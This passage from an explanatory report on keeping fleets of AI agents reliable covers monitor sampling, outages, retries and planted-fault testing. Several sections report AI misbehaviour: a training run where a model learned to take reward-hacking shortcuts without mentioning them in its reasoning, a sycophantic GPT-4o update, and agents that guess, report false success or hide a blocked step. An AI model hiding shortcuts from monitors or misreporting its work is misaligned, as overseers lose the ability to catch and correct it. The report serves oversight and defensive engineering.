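A test with one example of each kind of mistake would give all three monitors the same score. To tell them apart, the company has to show the monitor the same mistake several times, in different workers' traces. Correlated errors weakened the panels of judges in the same way.

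Checking only a random sample of the traces also causes misses, but these are random. If a monitor reads one trace in 100 and always recognises the mistake, it has an 18% chance of catching a mistake that 20 workers make and a 99% chance of catching one that 500 workers make. A small random sample can therefore be enough to find a widespread fault, but it will probably miss a one-off error, such as one worker deleting a table.

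Anthropic's security tests show that a failure can recur many thousands of times without being noticed if monitoring doesn't cover it. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, and that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI led it to search its old transcripts. A monitor that read one run in 100 at random and recognised the open connection just 1% of the time would have noticed it about 14 times, so bad luck is a poor explanation. Anthropic says that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards.

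A monitor can't find anything in transcripts it never receives, however good it is. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a separate batch, and that a wider scan found a fourth case, from January.

### How far to trust "caught at least once"

Anthropic's August report argues that serious harm from its internal agents is unlikely. One step in the argument, as thezvi summarises it, is that a model would have to think about a harmful plan so often that a monitor would catch it at least once. thezvi doubts this, partly because the signs of a serious problem may look like the lesser misbehaviour that developers already see and tolerate. In the date example, a monitor could flag 20 workers for guessing at a format, and the company could dismiss all 20 alarms because guesses usually turn out fine.

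METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples left out of the public version, they thought the monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would conclude.

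Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their doubts reflect informed judgement rather than a measured detection rate. Anthropic could have blocked publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The low rating also doesn't cover most failures in a fleet like the one in the date example. As thezvi notes, the report's scenario covers deliberate harm by models and excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Honest mistakes might be easier to catch, because the agent has no reason to hide them, or harder, because a worker that is sure the month comes first writes nothing suspicious in its reasoning.

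### A training accident that hid shortcuts

An agent's reasoning can also become less informative by accident. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, models sometimes find ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Google penalised these shortcuts, but in this run it mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut, even if it still took it.

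According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about shortcuts in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run.

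A company that counted only how often its agents wrote about shortcuts would have seen an apparent improvement while the problem got worse. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number that agents didn't mention would have grown from 11 to 46. A monitor that read only the reasoning could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts at first and 64% later.

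This was a single small run, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model. But Anthropic also found that a fraction of its training runs had used the models' reasoning by accident because several settings were wrong. It has since added technical safeguards. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

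Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts even at the end. But a monitor should compare the reasoning with the agent's actions, as Google's researchers did when they also examined the solutions. Otherwise a change in training could make the monitor less effective for every worker running on the new model, and it would raise fewer alarms.

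### When the monitor stops or falls behind

A fall in alarms can also mean that the monitor has stopped. A company that normally gets 10,000 alarms a day will notice if they stop, but one that gets two a day on average can expect none on about one day in seven even when the monitor is working.

Anthropic missed a gap of this kind for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. These filters guard against misuse and do not supervise a fleet, but a fleet's monitor could also stop without anyone noticing. A regular signal from the monitor would show whether it had crashed but not whether it was receiving data, which is one reason to test the monitor with planted errors.

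Overload is more gradual. Suppose the monitor can check one million actions a day and the fleet grows to produce 1.2 million. After five days, a million actions are waiting, and each alarm arrives a day late. To keep up, the company could check only five of every six actions, which would lower the detection rate from 99% to about 83%. If it skips actions at random, it will still notice a mistake that 20 workers make, but if it skips the same few services every day, mistakes in those services will go undetected.

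Human reviewers can fall behind in the same way. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one its monitors flagged. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for various faults, and returned them to use only after they were repaired. With so many faults to fix, the freeze looks like the right decision, though Anthropic has not said what it lost by stopping for a month.

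Anthropic responded much faster in July. It began searching its transcripts on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding signs that models may have reached the internet. But the earliest cases it then knew of had happened about three months before, in April.

Engineers say a system *fails closed* if work halts when a safeguard stops, and *fails open* if work continues. Which is better depends on whether an unwatched hour would cost more than an idle one. Suppose an idle hour costs the company $2,000, and the monitor and the people behind it normally prevent nine of the ten harmful actions a fleet attempts each day. An hour without them lets through an average of 0.375 extra harmful actions. If each costs $20,000 to put right, the unwatched hour costs $7,500 on average, and the company should halt the fleet. If each costs $500, the unwatched hour costs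 less than $200, and the work should continue.

The company can set different rules for different actions. Workers could keep editing their private copies of the code, which a reviewer will check anyway, while the software holds back deletions and changes to live services until the monitor is working again. Anthropic did something similar in the summer, when it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It has restarted most of them, but some are waiting for human review or a better monitor.

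Halting can also do damage. If the software stops the billing worker halfway through a live conversion, some invoices will have dates in the new format and the rest in the old one. The worker should finish or undo the step before stopping, but it can do that safely only if the company has decided in advance which steps the worker may complete without a monitor.

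## Faults that hit the whole fleet at once

If the company halts all work whenever its monitor stops, a single monitor crash idles 100 workers. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which several units fail together from a shared cause. It can happen without any worker passing an error to another.

### How shared causes undo the benefit of a spare

A spare is useful because two units rarely fail at the same time. Suppose the company runs two monitors, and each is down 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

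The *beta-factor model*, which engineers developed for nuclear power stations in the 1970s, allows for shared causes. It assumes that a share β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable every unit, and that the rest are independent. If *Q* is the chance that one unit is out, the chance that all *k* units are out is roughly

β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)ᵏ

If a tenth of each monitor's failures are shared, β is 0.1. Shared causes then disable both monitors 0.1% of the time, and independent failures overlap another 0.008% of the time. Both monitors are therefore down together for about nine and a half hours a year, more than ten times as long as if all their failures were independent.

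| Number of monitors | All out, no shared causes | All out, 1% of failures shared | All out, 10% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 0.1001% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Extra monitors can't bring the risk below β*Q*. When monitors share 10% of their failures, adding a third hardly helps, and two monitors that share only 1% are safer than ten that share 10%. β plays much the same role as the correlation in the formula for false agreement, which is 0.099 in the two-monitor example.

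The company could estimate β from its own records. If one monitor failed 20 times and two of those failures had a cause that also stopped the other monitor, β is about 0.1. But shared failures are rare, so a short record can be misleading. A fault that stops everything once every three years on average has a 72% chance of not occurring in a given year, and a company with only that year's log would estimate β at zero.

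The model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit. Many real causes would disable only some of them, such as 60 of the 100 workers. More detailed versions assign separate probabilities to failures of different sizes, but they need even more data.

### What the workers have in common

Besides its model, a worker depends on a *system prompt* (standing instructions it receives at the start of every task), a set of tools, and credentials that give it access to the company's services.

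| What the workers share | A fault that could affect them all | What could keep some of them working |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | An update makes the model careless with dates | Workers still on the old version or on another model |
| System prompt | An edit deletes the day-first rule | Workers with the previous prompt |
| Tools | A new search tool returns empty results | A second way to search the records |
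| Credentials | The shared access key expires at midnight | Separate keys that expire on different days |
| Provider | An outage makes the model unreachable | A provider with separate infrastructure |

Varying one shared component does not protect the fleet from faults in the others. If half of the 100 workers run on a different model but all use the same access key, all 100 still stop when the key expires at midnight.

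Some shared dependencies are hard to see from outside. Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many websites, and according to the outage tracker ThousandEyes (2025), a failure there in November 2025 affected both OpenAI and Anthropic. A company with workers from one of those developers and reviewers from the other might have lost both at once. Cloudflare has suppliers too, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that several Cloudflare services failed in June 2025 because they depended on Google Cloud.

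### A bad file on every machine

The June outage began with a few blank fields. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report, which describes Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. Ventrata's online checkout depended on Google Cloud and had trouble that day.

On May 29, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The release went smoothly because the faulty code ran only for a certain kind of policy, and none existed yet. On June 12, a policy change with blank fields entered a database that copies its contents around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed on the blank fields in every region, restarted and crashed again.

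Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. One of the largest took up to two hours and 40 minutes, because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all read from. Google's public status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed, so the first notice appeared about an hour late. Some customers' own monitoring also ran on Google Cloud and did not warn them.

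Releasing the code in stages gave no protection because the data that triggered the fault went everywhere at once. A fleet could have the same gap if the company tries new orchestrator software on five services before using it on all 100, but lets every edit to a shared guide reach all the workers immediately.

The November outage followed a similar path. Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day that a change to database permissions had made a query return duplicate rows. The query produces a file listing the traits a machine-learning model uses to tell bots from people. Cloudflare sends this file to every machine in its network. The file normally had about 60 traits, and the traffic software could handle at most 200. The duplicates pushed the file past that limit, the software failed, and visitors to customers' websites got error pages.

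Recovery took about three hours, partly because the fault came and went. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of its database servers had the new permissions. Each new file could therefore be good or bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially after Cloudflare's status page, which runs on outside infrastructure, went down by coincidence. They eventually stopped the new files and sent out an older one.

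Cloudflare was running two versions of its traffic software at the time, and the bad file affected both. The newer version returned errors, while the older one kept working but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked real people. Having two versions changed the symptoms but didn't prevent the failure. Monitoring that only counted error pages would have missed the problem on the older version.

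### When a fault also disables the means of repair

Facebook's engineers struggled to fix the October 2021 outage because it cut them off from their own equipment. A routine maintenance command, meant to measure spare capacity on the backbone network that connects the company's data centres, disconnected all the data centres instead (Facebook, 2021). An audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. Communications of the ACM cites the security expert Johnny Young, who found it alarming that the audit tool could be a single point of failure.

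A second safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites tell the rest of the internet where to find its services. Each site stops doing this if it can't reach the data centres, because that normally means its own connection is faulty. With the backbone down, none of the sites could reach the data centres, so they all stopped. The address servers were still running, but nobody could reach them.

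Suppose each of the 100 workers in a fleet stops when it loses contact with the orchestrator. This rule would prevent a single stray worker from continuing with outdated instructions, but a brief fault in the orchestrator's connection would stop the whole fleet.

Facebook's engineers could not get in remotely, even through a separate emergency network, and many of their diagnostic tools needed the failed address system. They had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed the work. Once the backbone was back, the engineers restored services gradually, because power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres and a sudden increase could have caused new failures. Regular drills helped, although none had simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

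A company that relies on AI agents to investigate outages could be in the same position. If the agents run on the model service that has failed, they stop working just when the company needs them.

### Acting on a check that is out of date

Amazon's outage of October 2025 started in an automated system that resembles a small fleet. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) gives the details. DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon services use, and programs find it by looking up its address record. A program called the Planner decides which servers the record should list. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply its plans from separate locations, so that the work continues if one location fails. They interfered with one another like this:

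1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner continued to produce newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor did not repeat its check and overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted the old plan as part of a routine clean-up, which left DynamoDB's address record empty.

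The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to restore the record themselves, about two hours and 40 minutes later. The three Enactors protected Amazon against losing one location, but this fault could occur only because more than one Enactor was running.

AI agents can have the same kind of fault because an agent may spend minutes generating text between reading a file and acting on it. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent that reads a travel date of 14 June and starts to prepare a flight booking. The traveller then changes the date to 21 June through another agent, but the first agent still books the flight for 14 June. Khan calls this *stale generation*.

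In June 2026, Khan reported searching for the anomaly in 1,242 published traces from the Berkeley project on multi-agent failures. The software could convert only 600 of them into a form it could analyse, and found no cases. With that many traces, the true rate could still be as high as 0.61%. But the anomaly can occur only when agents read and then rewrite shared data, which happened in only a small fraction of the traces.

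Khan also built six small systems from common templates and ran each 100 times with GPT-4o. The anomaly never appeared in the five whose agents had no shared data to rewrite. In the sixth, where three agents shared a workspace, it appeared in 90 of 100 runs. The search is reassuring about fleets whose workers share nothing they can change, but it is weak evidence about fleets with shared files. Khan also reproduced a real case in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, where one update silently erased another.

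An outdated value doesn't always change an agent's decision. Khan took cases from other test runs and gave the agents the current value to see whether they would decide differently. An editor that wrote its own text made the same decision in all 100 cases. An engineer that also had the original request changed its decision in 18 of 33 cases, and a reviewer of the shared document changed its verdict in all 43. This suggests that supervisors need current data more than some workers do.

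One way to prevent the anomaly is to check just before writing whether the data has changed, and to redo the work if it has. In Khan's comparisons, this increased token use by about 8% on one set of tasks and did not clearly increase it on the others. When conflicts were more frequent, each one led to roughly one repeated generation. Making agents wait their turn used more tokens in the worst case, up to 2.3 times as many as having no protection. Amazon's Enactor checked only once, before it started.

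### Overload that outlasts its cause

Engineers corrected DynamoDB's address record at 2:25 a.m., but the disruption continued until 2:20 p.m. They spent most of the extra time fixing the problems that the first fault had caused.

Amazon rents out computers through EC2. A management program holds a temporary lease on each physical server and uses DynamoDB to renew it every few minutes. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases ran out. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added another to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14, engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the management machines, which emptied their queues. The leases were back by 5:28.

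Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary problem overloads a system, and the system's own response keeps it overloaded after the problem has gone. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives a simple example. A service that can handle 300 requests per second receives 280. Something slows it down, the requests time out, and every client retries. The service now receives 560 requests per second and can't catch up, even after the cause of the slowdown is gone.

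*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30. Clients repeated any request that went unanswered for four steps. The server recovered from a mild surge. After a more serious one, the backlog kept growing even after new requests returned to their normal rate, because the server wasted its capacity on repeats of requests it had already answered.

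Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace such failures to parts that disturb one another as each tries to restore its own normal state. Shedding load is the usual emergency response, but they found that the failure in their example could also be removed by making clients wait longer after each attempt or by having the server handle original requests before repeats. The second change avoids the extra waiting.

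Metastable failures account for some of the worst cloud outages. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes 22 such failures at 11 organisations, drawn from a search of hundreds of public incident reports. They included at least four of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages in a decade. Repeated requests sustained more than half of the 22. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. The reports often lacked detail, so the researchers could class some cases only as plausible, and smaller failures would never have been made public.

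Operators accept the risk because spare capacity is expensive. In one of the survey's examples, a database can handle 300 requests per second, but a cache of recent answers serves 90% of requests, so the whole system can handle 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database receives ten times what it can handle. A company that buys just enough model capacity for a normal day takes a similar risk.

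### When an orchestrator reassigns the work

Suppose tasks usually take eight minutes, and the orchestrator reassigns any task that a worker hasn't finished in ten. If the model service slows down and tasks take twelve minutes, the orchestrator starts a second worker on every task while the first is still working. This doubles the number of active workers, which slows the service further. Even after the provider fixes the original problem, the load from the duplicates may keep tasks above ten minutes, so the orchestrator continues to reassign work that was about to finish.

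The rule would have been harmless with one stuck worker. The orchestrator could avoid this failure by checking whether the first worker is making progress, or by stopping it before starting a replacement. Huang and colleagues' cases predate today's AI fleets, so we can't tell from them how often this happens in practice, but Amazon's lease manager failed in much the same way.

Reassigning a task can also repeat its effects. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, warns that an action may have happened even if the reply never arrived. The billing worker could send 500 corrected invoices and lose its connection before reporting back, and its replacement would send them again. Engineers try to make such operations *idempotent*, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. A unique number for each invoice would let the mail system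 discard the duplicates.

### How retries multiply

A fleet often has several levels that can retry a failed request. Suppose the orchestrator gives a task to up to three workers in turn, each worker attempts the necessary search three times, and the search tool's software makes three calls per attempt. If the records service is down, each task leads to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls, and the fleet's 100 tasks lead to 2,700. With five such levels, the load on the service at the bottom grows by a factor of 243, according to the Amazon article.

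The growth is easy to overlook in testing. The fleet stops after its first successful call or its 27th failure, so if each call fails independently with probability *f*, the average number of calls per task is

1 + *f* + *f*² + … + *f*²⁶ = (1 − *f*²⁷)/(1 − *f*)

| Share of calls that fail | Average calls per task |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.4 |
| 100% | 27 |

When failures are occasional, retries add very few calls and rescue nearly every task. They add many calls only when the service is already failing badly. In an overload, calls also stop failing independently, because each extra call makes the others more likely to fail.

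The Amazon Builders' Library generally recommends retrying at only one level, which would limit each task in the example to three calls. It also recommends waiting longer after each failure and randomizing the wait, so that clients don't all retry at once. Google's Service Control did neither when it restarted. Randomizing matters for a fleet of identical workers because they might all follow the same instruction to wait one minute and try again. A circuit breaker, which the next section covers, stops the calls altogether.

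Software should enforce limits on retries, rather than leaving them only in the workers' instructions. A conventional program stops after its third attempt, but an agent may look for another route to the same overloaded service. In Heng's budget experiment, a software limit worked after a live count had mostly failed.

### Faults in the model service

A fault in a model can reach every worker without producing an error message. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later said that its usual evaluations and a small trial with users had looked good, and that it had released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

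If a fleet's reviewer becomes too agreeable, the company could mistake this for an improvement, because the reviewer would also reject fewer changes if its workers were making fewer mistakes. The company could tell the difference by regularly giving the reviewer some changes known to be wrong.

Faults in the infrastructure that runs a model can affect workers less evenly. In September 2025, Anthropic published a post-mortem of three overlapping bugs that had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. One bug sent requests to servers configured for a different kind of job. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. A user whose request went to the wrong servers was likely to have later requests sent there too. In a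 fleet, such a fault would leave most workers unharmed and make a few fail repeatedly, a pattern that the beta-factor model fits poorly.

A fault in a component outside the models can stop several of them at once if they share it. On 27 February 2026, Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that serves all its Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reports that certain requests then disrupted the filter and reduced its capacity, which caused errors for one hour and 58 minutes. The errors affected all three generations of Gemini models on its Vertex AI service. Automated monitoring alerted engineers after 17 minutes, and they reversed the change and added capacity.

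A fleet that used one Gemini model as the worker and another as the reviewer would have had trouble with both. Customers who paid for reserved capacity also got errors, though most of theirs ended 20 minutes earlier. AI agents had no part in causing the outage, but it also hit products built on Gemini, including tools for customer-service agents and the AI agent that handles Google Cloud's own customer support.

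Some customers received an error code that normally means they have made too many requests. An orchestrator that interpreted the code that way might have slowed its workers down, which would have helped. It might also have moved the work to another Gemini model, where it would have failed for the same reason.

### How far the comparison with ordinary software holds

The cloud outages were mostly easy to notice because programs crashed or returned errors. Copies of the same program also failed in the same way, which helped Google's engineers find the fault behind their outage within ten minutes.

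But ordinary software can also fail quietly, as Cloudflare's older version did when it scored every visitor as a bot. Amazon's support centre had a similar problem during the October outage, even though it moved to another region as planned. Engineers had designed it to bypass an account-information system if that system failed to respond properly. Instead, the system returned invalid information, so the bypass never triggered and legitimate customers couldn't get in.

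Agents probably fail quietly more often than conventional programs, because they can improvise. If the billing records were unavailable for an hour, a conventional program that needed them would stop with an error, but an agent might guess the format, finish the change and report success. By the time anyone reviewed the guesses, the records would be available again and nothing would look wrong. Stojanovska and colleagues saw a mild form of this quiet failure when a worker blocked by a website did not report the block to its orchestrator. After an outage, the company should therefore recheck everything that depended on the missing service, including tasks whose workers reported no difficulty.

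AI workers can also limit the damage by improvising. An agent that received Cloudflare's oversized file might have noticed the duplicate rows and removed them. Even copies of one model don't always respond to a problem in the same way, so a fault that would stop every copy of an ordinary program might stop only 40 of 100 AI workers. The failure would be smaller but harder to investigate, because the workers could describe the same missing records in dozens of different ways.

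The difference matters most when agents make the repairs themselves. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), who writes about software reliability, discusses a proposal to have agents respond to outages first and call a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. The danger is a complicated outage in which the agents don't recognise that they are stuck and their attempts make it worse. Engineers would then have to understand the original fault and the agents' changes together, possibly while the agents were still making more.

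Hochstein's August 2026 description of an outage was a forecast. The closest precedent in these reports comes from Amazon's conventional automation. During the October outage, health checks wrongly failed some working servers and removed them from service, then restored them when the next check passed. This switching overloaded the checking system, which then removed even more capacity. Engineers stopped the cycle by turning off automatic removals, and later disabled the DynamoDB Planner and Enactors worldwide until they could fix them. Turning the automation off was enough because it had no other way to act. An AI agent with a terminal and broad permissions might find another way, so turning it off may also mean revoking its credentials.

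## Limiting the spread and finding the source

Revoking an agent's credentials stops it from making further changes, but by then its mistake may have reached dozens of services. Other defences act earlier, but each blocks only some of the ways an error can spread.

### Before the work starts

The company in the date example could write one rule: "The old dates put the day first, so 03/04/2026 means 3 April." A conventional program would copy it word for word into every worker's instructions, so the orchestrator couldn't shorten it or leave it out. Even a 50-word rule would add only about 7,000 tokens across 100 workers.

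*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of losing such rules by removing constraints and other essential details from agents' plans. MetaGPT, a team of programming agents that keeps its messages in a shared record, still completed more than 90% of the tasks it could normally do. Camel, in which two agents pass messages back and forth, completed about 67%. The systems did different tasks, so the shared record may not explain the whole gap.

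Copying a rule exactly doesn't help if the rule is bad. When the researchers made the user's request vague or contradictory, MetaGPT completed at most 13.7% of its usual tasks. That score is somewhat unfair, because no agent can meet two incompatible demands. But some agents noticed that a request was vague and had no way to ask about it, a problem a company can easily fix.

The company can also try a new instruction on five services before giving it to the other 95, which engineers call a *staged release*. Suppose the orchestrator has a 1% chance of getting the rule wrong for all 100 services. If the trial always reveals the mistake, the average number of wrong services per job falls from 1 to 0.05. The other 95 services have to wait while someone checks the first five.

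The trial has to include dates that the mistake would change. Swapping the day and month turns 132 of the 365 dates in a year into a different valid date. The others stay the same, like 4 April, or have only one valid reading, like 25 December. One random date would expose the wrong rule 36% of the time, and ten would expose it 99% of the time, provided that someone knows for certain which day each one refers to.

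Small trials are much worse at finding faults that affect few workers. If a new model fails on one service in ten, a trial on five services has a 41% chance of including a failure, and the company would need to test 22 for a 90% chance. Edits to shared guides and settings need a trial too, as Google's June 2025 outage showed. The case for staged release in AI fleets rests mainly on this arithmetic and on experience with ordinary software.

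### While the workers run

Permissions can keep a mistake inside one service. Each worker could read every service's records but change only its own service, and someone else would have to approve any edit to the shared guide. Limiting what workers can read would be riskier, because they may need the records to work out what a date means. The main drawback is that a worker who finds a real mistake in the guide has to wait for approval to correct it.

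Retries help when a message gets lost, as long as repeating it does no harm. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed, duplicated or altered messages between agents, in a study with more than 29,000 runs. In one test, resending lost messages and discarding duplicates raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Capping the number of attempts keeps retries from overloading a service that is already failing.

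Software retries only when it receives an error. If a worker writes the date 2026-13-04, a program rejects it because there is no thirteenth month, and the worker can try again. But if the worker swaps the day and month on an invoice from 3 April and writes 2026-03-04, the program accepts it as a valid date, so there is no error to trigger a retry.

A *circuit breaker* is a program that stops calls to a component that keeps failing. After five failures in a row, for example, it could block all calls for a minute, then let one through as a test and resume normal traffic if that call succeeds. In the earlier retry example, 100 tasks made 2,700 calls to a records service that was down. A breaker shared by the whole fleet would let through about 65 calls in an hour. Occasional failures would rarely trigger it. If each call has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that five given calls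 in a row all fail is 1 in 100,000.

The company should also tell workers to wait while the breaker blocks their calls, since they might otherwise guess the date format.

The same idea can stop a bad instruction. Suppose workers normally get 5% of services wrong, and the reviewer rejects only wrong changes. If the mistakes were independent, the reviewer would reject five or more of the first eight changes in only about one in 65,000 jobs. When it rejects that many, the software should stop giving out the instruction until a person has looked at it. This won't work if the reviewer misreads the dates in the same way as the workers.

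Saved states, or *checkpoints*, let the company undo an error that has already spread. Saving takes time, but so does repeating the work done since the last save. Suppose a save takes *c* minutes, failures come every *M* minutes on average, and the fleet saves every *t* minutes. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so the share of time lost is about

*c*/*t* + *t*/(2*M*)

This is lowest when *t* = √(2*cM*). With one-minute saves and a failure every 20 hours, the fleet should save every 49 minutes.

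That schedule suits crashes, which people notice immediately. People may not notice a wrong date for weeks, and by then the latest checkpoints will contain it too. The company should therefore keep the original text of every date until it has confirmed the conversion, because 2026-03-04 alone doesn't show whether a worker swapped the day and month. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't undo an invoice that a customer has already received.

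### At the handoffs

A claim can seem better established each time an agent repeats it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes this as an error gaining authority, and proposes that every message include a record of its origin so that people can trace and reverse these errors.

In the date example, the bookings worker's note could read, "Month first. Source: one booking dated 03/04/2026. Not confirmed." Anyone who reads it can see that the date fits either format. But a label may not be enough, since the agents that Gong and colleagues studied were just as likely to go wrong when a message was marked as unverified. Having the software hold back unconfirmed notes would be safer.

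Zhou and colleagues tested a check of this kind. Software examined whether a message contained the evidence the next agent needed, and fetched the evidence again if it was not there. The check raised the success rate from 55.6% to 100% when part of the evidence was missing, and from 50% to 100% when the evidence was attached to the wrong item. Resending messages did little for these faults. Of 106 failures, resending repaired 68% and the evidence check repaired the rest, with no overlap.

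The check worked because it went back to the original source. Forwarding another copy of a corrupted message only repeated the error. The new evidence must also arrive by an undamaged route. In a system with only one route, the protections rescued all 18 runs when the fault affected only the first delivery, but none when it also affected the repeat delivery.

A conventional program can check the converted services without the model's bias toward reading dates the American way. It can run ten dates with known meanings through each one, or recalculate when payments were due and compare the results with bank records. Asking the billing department takes longer, but one answer can settle the format for every service that uses it.

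### Which defences would stop the wrong dates

The table applies these defences to two causes of the same failure. In one, the orchestrator leaves out the day-first rule and all 100 workers read the dates the American way. In the other, the bookings worker writes a wrong note in the shared file and 40 other workers follow it.

| Defence | When it acts | If the rule is missing | If the shared note is wrong |
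|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the rule to every worker | Before work starts | Prevents the failure | Gives readers a reason to doubt the note |
| Try the instruction on five services | After five conversions | Limits the damage to five services | Misses a note written later |
| Require approval for shared notes | When the worker writes the note | No effect | Stops the note if the approver checks it |
| Cap retries and use a circuit breaker on failed calls | Never, because no call fails | No effect | No effect |
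| Attach sources and doubts | When others read the note | No effect | Shows how weak the evidence is |
| Test each service with known dates | Before a change goes live | Stops every wrong change | Stops every wrong change |
| Keep the original dates | After someone finds the error | Allows repair | Allows repair |

The test with known dates gives the most protection for the effort here, because it handles both causes and the company has to write it only once. The other defences are still useful for faults that no simple test can detect.

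### Testing a fleet with planted faults

A company can test its defences by causing faults on purpose. MAS-FIRE includes 15 kinds of fault, which Jia and colleagues introduce by changing agents' instructions, rewriting their outputs, or duplicating and redirecting messages. They then take the tasks a system normally completes and measure how many it can still complete.

Such tests can reveal weaknesses that a normal run wouldn't. When the researchers damaged agents' plans, MetaGPT, whose agents work in a fixed order, completed as few as 44% of its usual tasks. Table-Critic, in which a judge can send work back for correction, completed more than 89% of its own. Duplicated and misdirected messages did little harm to MetaGPT because programmed filters removed them. The experiments used GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, so a company would need to repeat them with its own models.

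*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can introduce faults in messages between agents, model calls and tool calls. It produces matching traces of normal and faulty runs, but people still have to compare the traces themselves.

A company can also plant errors to estimate how many real ones a reviewer misses. Suppose it adds 50 wrong changes to the reviewer's queue, and the reviewer catches 40 of them along with 12 real errors. If real errors are as hard to catch as planted ones, the reviewer caught about 80% of the real errors too, so there were about 15 and about three got through. The company must remove every planted change before release.

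Showing that a reviewer is very reliable takes many planted errors. If the reviewer catches all 30 in a test, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 90%. In the earlier example, a reviewer needs to catch about 98% of errors to keep the risk for 100 services down to 10%. To be 95% confident that it does, the company would have to plant 149 errors and see the reviewer catch every one. The company should also count swapped dates separately, because a reviewer could miss all of them and still have a good average.

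Natural errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) compared methods for finding the first wrong step in a failed run. A simple program that used only the words in each step found 66% of planted errors but 20% of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of planted errors and 55% of natural ones. The two methods had identical scores overall, although they found very different errors.

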